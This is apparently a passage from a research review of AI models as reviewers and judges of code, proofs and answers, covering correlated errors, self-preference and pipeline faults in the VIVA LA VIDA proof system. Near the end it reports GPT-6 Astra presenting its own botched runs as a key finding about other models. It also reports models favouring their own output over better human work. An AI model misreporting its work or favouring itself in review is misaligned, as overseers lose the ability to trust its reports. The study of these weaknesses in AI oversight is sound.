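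Instructions also strongly affect how an agent reviews. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 on the same benchmark, it had a precision of 39.9% and a recall of 10.1%. They suggest that agents focus on distant code and overlook obvious faults in the change. But they had instructed the agent to report only issues it was certain of and to ignore general code quality. Of the 1,505 comments in the answer key, 626 concern maintainability and readability, so the agent would have missed many of these however well it read the code.

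### What could explain the conflict

| Study | What the reviewer gained | How it was chosen | How success was scored | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | about 500 tokens of old code and test outlines | fixed rules | combined score, with penalties for false comments | lower scores |
| Sun and colleagues | about 150 lines of current code, in the best setting | position and similarity | any comment that reproduced the human revision | higher scores |
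| Zhang and colleagues | three passages | search of the repository | F1 against a list checked by engineers | little change |
| Li and colleagues | files and search results, up to a limit | the agent | F1 against the same list | higher F1 than other agents |

The choice of model probably doesn't explain why the first two studies conflict, because both tested DeepSeek-V3. Its score fell by about a third in Kumar's study, while its success rate rose by about a sixth in the Go study.

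Scoring could account for some of the conflict. The three largest terms in Kumar's score are

$$0.40r + 0.25p - 0.25h$$

where $r$ is recall, $p$ is precision and $h$ is the share of comments that the reviewer made up. In an example with invented numbers, human reviewers raised five issues. Without context, a reviewer writes four comments, of which two match a human one and none are made up. With context it writes eight, of which three match and two are made up. If precision is the share of comments that match, these terms give

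$$0.40 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.285$$

$$0.40 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.375 - 0.25 \times 0.25 \approx 0.271$$

The score falls even though the reviewer found another issue. In the Go study, the extra match could only have raised the score, and the made-up comments would not have lowered it. Something like this may have happened in Kumar's study, since Kumar mentions that models made up more in the fullest setting. But the paper gives each model's detection rate only for the setting with just the change, so it doesn't show whether the models also found fewer issues.

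The added code also differed. Sun and colleagues showed the current version of the code and marked any changed lines within it, while Kumar added the old version separately. Kumar suggests marking the boundary between changed and unchanged code as a next step. If the old code caused the drop, repeating Kumar's test with the current code and its changes marked would raise the scores. Until someone tries this, the lower scores are weak evidence that context distracts reviewers in general.

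### Newer reviewers that explore the repository

Kumar's models could not look anything up, but current reviewers usually can. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. It doesn't separate the effects of the two. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz added that the reviewer still often lacks access to the developer's intentions and the full environment in which the code will run.

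The way background material is presented affects newer models' reviews too. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol access to the repository in every condition and varied which parts of the producer's trace it saw and in what form. Recall was 23.0% without the trace, 25.9% with the full trace and 30.4% with an organised map of it. The full trace helped in only four of six combinations of producer and review software. The producer's messages alone raised average recall to 29.0%.

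Even with access to everything, reviewers match only a minority of known bugs. In *PROBE* (2026), Claude Opus 5 searched five repositories and found 21.2% of the 755 bugs on the reference list, with 10.0% precision. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well. *PROBE* also concludes that such agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix, so reports that didn't match the list weren't necessarily false.

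Other evidence suggests that reviewers need both wider knowledge of the project and closer reading of the code. According to *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), automated tools rarely raise points about design, documentation or maintainability, which often depend on knowing the project. For example, a human reviewer asked for a change in how a setting was read, to match existing code. But *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), a study of developers' responses to the review tool CodeRabbit, puts reducing misunderstandings of the lines under review first, ahead of better knowledge of how the repository fits together.

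Context can also be wrong. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a faulty condition in a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers. A code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was meant to do, and every model tested approved the change. Running the code might have exposed the fault, but Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 6.9%. They spent most of their other turns reading and searching.

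## Whether separate reviewers miss the same errors

One reviewer finds only some of the faults in a piece of work, so developers often add more reviewers. Giving each one its own session removes the shared context, but reviewers that run on the same model still have the same training and may all overlook the same things. Reviewers that get the same material also lack the same information. If ten reviewers read only the sales report, none would see the euro and dollar signs, so ten approvals would be no better evidence about the currencies than one.

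### The chance that two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share $p$ of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss $p^2$. If they tend to miss the same errors, the share is higher:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same errors. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each reviewer's results have variance $p(1-p)$, and multiplying this by $r$ gives the covariance of the two reviewers' results.

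If each reviewer misses 20% of errors ($p = 0.2$) and their misses have correlation $r$, both miss 4% of errors at $r = 0$, 12% at $r = 0.5$ and 20% at $r = 1$. Adding the second reviewer therefore reduces missed errors by 16 percentage points when misses are independent, but only 8 points at $r = 0.5$. In general, a correlation of $r$ reduces the benefit by a fraction $r$.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even when their training differs. In the earlier example with 100 artifacts, the two reviewers judged each artifact independently, but half of the faults were invisible to both. That alone gives their misses a correlation of about 0.5 across all 20 faults.

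For a panel of $n$ reviewers, statisticians use the effective sample size, which is the number of independent reviewers that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

At $r = 0.5$, even a very large panel provides less independent information than two independent reviewers would. This comparison doesn't directly predict how often the panel's majority vote is right.

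### Measured correlations between models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured $r$ for nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

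The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Choosing judges from different families made little difference, with a correlation of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before they answered raised the average to 0.46.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some examples were ambiguous, so "wrong" may only mean that the models read a sentence differently from most people. But even on the 179 examples where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli cautions that the correlation may differ in code review.

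Newer models can be more accurate and still share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.56, they would both be wrong on 4.8%, more than seven times as many. Hossain and colleagues measured a ratio of 7.7.

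In one study, researchers trained two copies of a small Qwen model that differed only in the random seed. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This is some evidence that copies of one model share more errors than different models of similar strength do.

The table uses the formula to show what these correlations would mean for two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors. The last column is only an illustration, because none of these judges was looking for faults in finished work.

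| Pair of judges | Study | Correlation | Errors both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model and a small open one | Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 5.1% |
| Two copies of a small model, trained with different seeds | Hossain and colleagues | 0.36 to 0.39 | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Models from different families | Kohli | 0.39 | 10.2% |
| Two Gemini models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 10.4% |
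| Leading models from different companies | Hossain and colleagues | 0.42 | 10.7% |
| Models from the same family | Kohli | 0.44 | 11.0% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 13.0% |

The small open models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, so a reviewer that weak would probably raise many false alarms, even though the top row might make it seem a good partner for a strong one. Adding five of them to six leading models doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the enlarged panel's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second set of questions, about safety, the enlarged panel did better (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

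*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But the error in a forecast depends partly on how the event turned out, which is the same for every model, so these figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are.

### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

Some reviewers work out their own answer and compare it with the producer's. If the reviewer and producer arrive at the same wrong answer, the reviewer will take the match as confirmation.

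Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often 71 models made the same errors on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Using one model's answers to grade the others overrated models less accurate than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it were counted as correct.

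Majority voting doesn't fix shared errors. On questions about Colombian law, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which one. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about code reviewers and predicts that using copies of one model family will make the problem worse.

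### Reviewing the same model's work

A producer and a reviewer can share errors just as two reviewers can. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with medical questions about images. In a new context, each reviewer judged wrong answers from six models without knowing which model had written them. Reviewers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was in general and how convincing each wrong answer was.

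Hiding the author's name doesn't seem to help much either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. They favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount. The bias was slightly smaller when each answer showed its author's name.

However, some apparent favouritism may only reflect how hard the questions are. A model that gets a question wrong will often fail to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this with models of similar ability. On competition mathematics, measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.8%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, 7 of 11 models still significantly preferred their own answers. If difficulty is the cause, switching to another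 company's model of the same ability won't help much, but a more capable reviewer might.

Song's comparison of reviewers from different developers is consistent with this. GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of about 32% on artifacts produced by Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude scored 28.6% on the same artifacts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27% to 29% and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash 24% to 27%, so using a different model did not always improve the review.

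The other developers' models also made a new kind of mistake. Song attributes 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool specific to Claude did not exist. A keyword search sorted the false alarms, and nobody checked its results by hand.

Self-preference also appears in tests on ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In a later round, none of six models met that standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models also preferred their own output to better human work. A reviewer with this preference might reject a person's correction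 of its own model's mistake. But comparing a model's work with a person's can't show whether the model prefers its own work or AI work in general. If the latter, a reviewer from another company could have the same bias.

### Three reviewers and an unsolved problem

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system of the same name that searches for proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The system had to rely on reviewers from different companies because nothing else could check its work. It worked on an open problem in which two people exchange bits so that one can learn the other's message, while an adversary erases some of the bits. Mathematicians know that some scheme works when the adversary erases 3/5 of the bits and that none works at 2/3, but they don't know where the limit lies in between.

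The researchers ran the system three times, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7 writing the proofs. The runs took 186 hours in total and cost $5,694. A coordinator checked whether each of the 37 attempts claimed to be a complete solution, without judging whether it was correct. Twelve did, and these went to three reviewers running on the same three models. The system would accept a proof only if all three reviewers approved it, and it accepted none of the twelve.

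The published counts show what each reviewer did with the 12 attempts:

| Reviewer | Approved | Rejected after reading | No judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Gemini approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected. All three put the limit at 2/3. Gemini's reviews included the phrase "mathematically rigorous, complete, and elegantly resolves the open problem". If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. Requiring two approvals instead of unanimity would also have blocked all three attempts.

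Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models protected the system. This is plausible, but no expert ruled on the three disputed proofs, so it isn't certain that GPT-5.4 was right to reject them. The researchers say they have seen no progress on the problem. The sample is also small, with 12 reviewed attempts at a single problem.

They also did not test whether sampling one model repeatedly would have worked as well. A second Gemini reviewer might have rejected some of the proofs the first approved. Gemini had also written 10 of the 12 attempts, so at least one of the three proofs it approved was its own. The benefit may therefore have come from using a different model, from getting any second opinion, or from not letting a model judge its own work.

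*RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, recommends combining different models over sampling one model again. It also suggests settling disagreements by running a simulation, which adds evidence that a vote can't provide. The models it tested rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Requiring unanimous approval from such reviewers would block even more correct designs.

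### Technical failures stored as rejections

Claude's ten missing judgments had a more serious effect than the disagreement. In eight cases the system could not read Claude's reply, and in two it received a technical error, but it stored all ten as rejections. Because all three reviewers had to approve a proof, the system could not have accepted a correct one in ten of the twelve cases, whatever GPT-5.4 and Gemini decided.

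Each run finished normally and without a warning, and its records looked as if three reviewers had read a proof and found it wrong. In one example, GPT-5.4 and Gemini found real faults while Claude returned an error instead of a review, but the system stored the same value for all three. Anyone who used these values to measure agreement between the reviewers would have overestimated it.

Each rule is sensible by itself. A technical error shouldn't let an unchecked proof through, and unanimity guards against a careless reviewer. Together they can block almost everything. Even if each of three reviewers failed to return a readable answer only 5% of the time, independently, the system would reject about 14% of sound work for technical reasons:

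$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$$

Xu and colleagues suggest storing an abstention separately from a rejection and alerting the operator immediately. The system could then ask the reviewer again or find another. Agent-as-a-Verifier already makes a similar distinction between "unavailable" and "failed" outcomes. The researchers haven't fully diagnosed Claude's failures, but they suspect the software had trouble parsing its long replies.

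Models can make the same mistake when they interpret results. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

### Critiques stored as facts

VIVA LA VIDA also kept a library of lemmas, smaller results that later attempts could reuse. A program extracted them from proof attempts and reviews, taking only statements that appeared there with a proof. Of the 93 lemmas added during the three runs, 69 came from proof attempts and 24 from reviews of rejected attempts.

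One reviewer showed that an equation in a failed proof gave $p = 4/9$, not $5/8$ as the proof claimed. The arithmetic is right, and the program stored the result as a separate lemma. But the equation came from a proof that the reviewers had rejected. The lemma would look like an established fact about the problem to a model that later retrieved it, with no sign that it was written to refute an argument. Other lemmas from reviews were true but useless, such as one that amounted to $2/3 > 3/5$.

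Three of the 36 reviews were approvals from Gemini and ten contained no judgment, so Xu and colleagues are not quite right to treat them all as refutations on the grounds that the system rejected every attempt. Some of the 24 lemmas may therefore have come from a review that endorsed the proof. The lemmas from proof attempts were no better verified, because no attempt had passed review. But the lemmas from critiques had also lost the context that explained what they meant.

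These lemmas did reach later attempts. The library answered 1,469 requests from the models writing proofs, and 174 of the answers (11.8%) cited at least one lemma from a review. Nearly all of those 174 answers went to the GPT-5.4 run. None of that run's own attempts ever reached the reviewers, so the lemmas came from other runs through the shared library. The researchers didn't measure whether the lemmas did any harm, which would require repeating the runs without them.

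The extraction program was much better at filtering bad proofs. In an earlier test, the proof writer was instructed to invent an argument and claim success. The program took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of the eight invented attempts, compared with 3.82 from each genuine one. Its designers had built it to treat the proof writer as unreliable, but had not considered that a reviewer's comments could also be misleading.

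A verdict can lose its context as easily as a report can. Suppose a reviewer rejects the sales report and writes, "If both figures were in euros, growth would be 25%." If the pipeline stores only "growth would be 25%", the objection will seem to support the error. Likewise, a reviewer that saw only the report may approve its arithmetic, and an agent that later reads "approved" may assume someone checked the currencies.

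One remedy is to stop extracting lemmas from critiques, though this would also discard anything useful in them. Another is to label each statement with the argument it was meant to refute, and to show that label whenever a model retrieves it. Xu and colleagues also suggest marking every lemma from a rejected attempt or its reviews as provisional. VIVA LA VIDA already recorded where each lemma came from, but never used that information to decide what to store.
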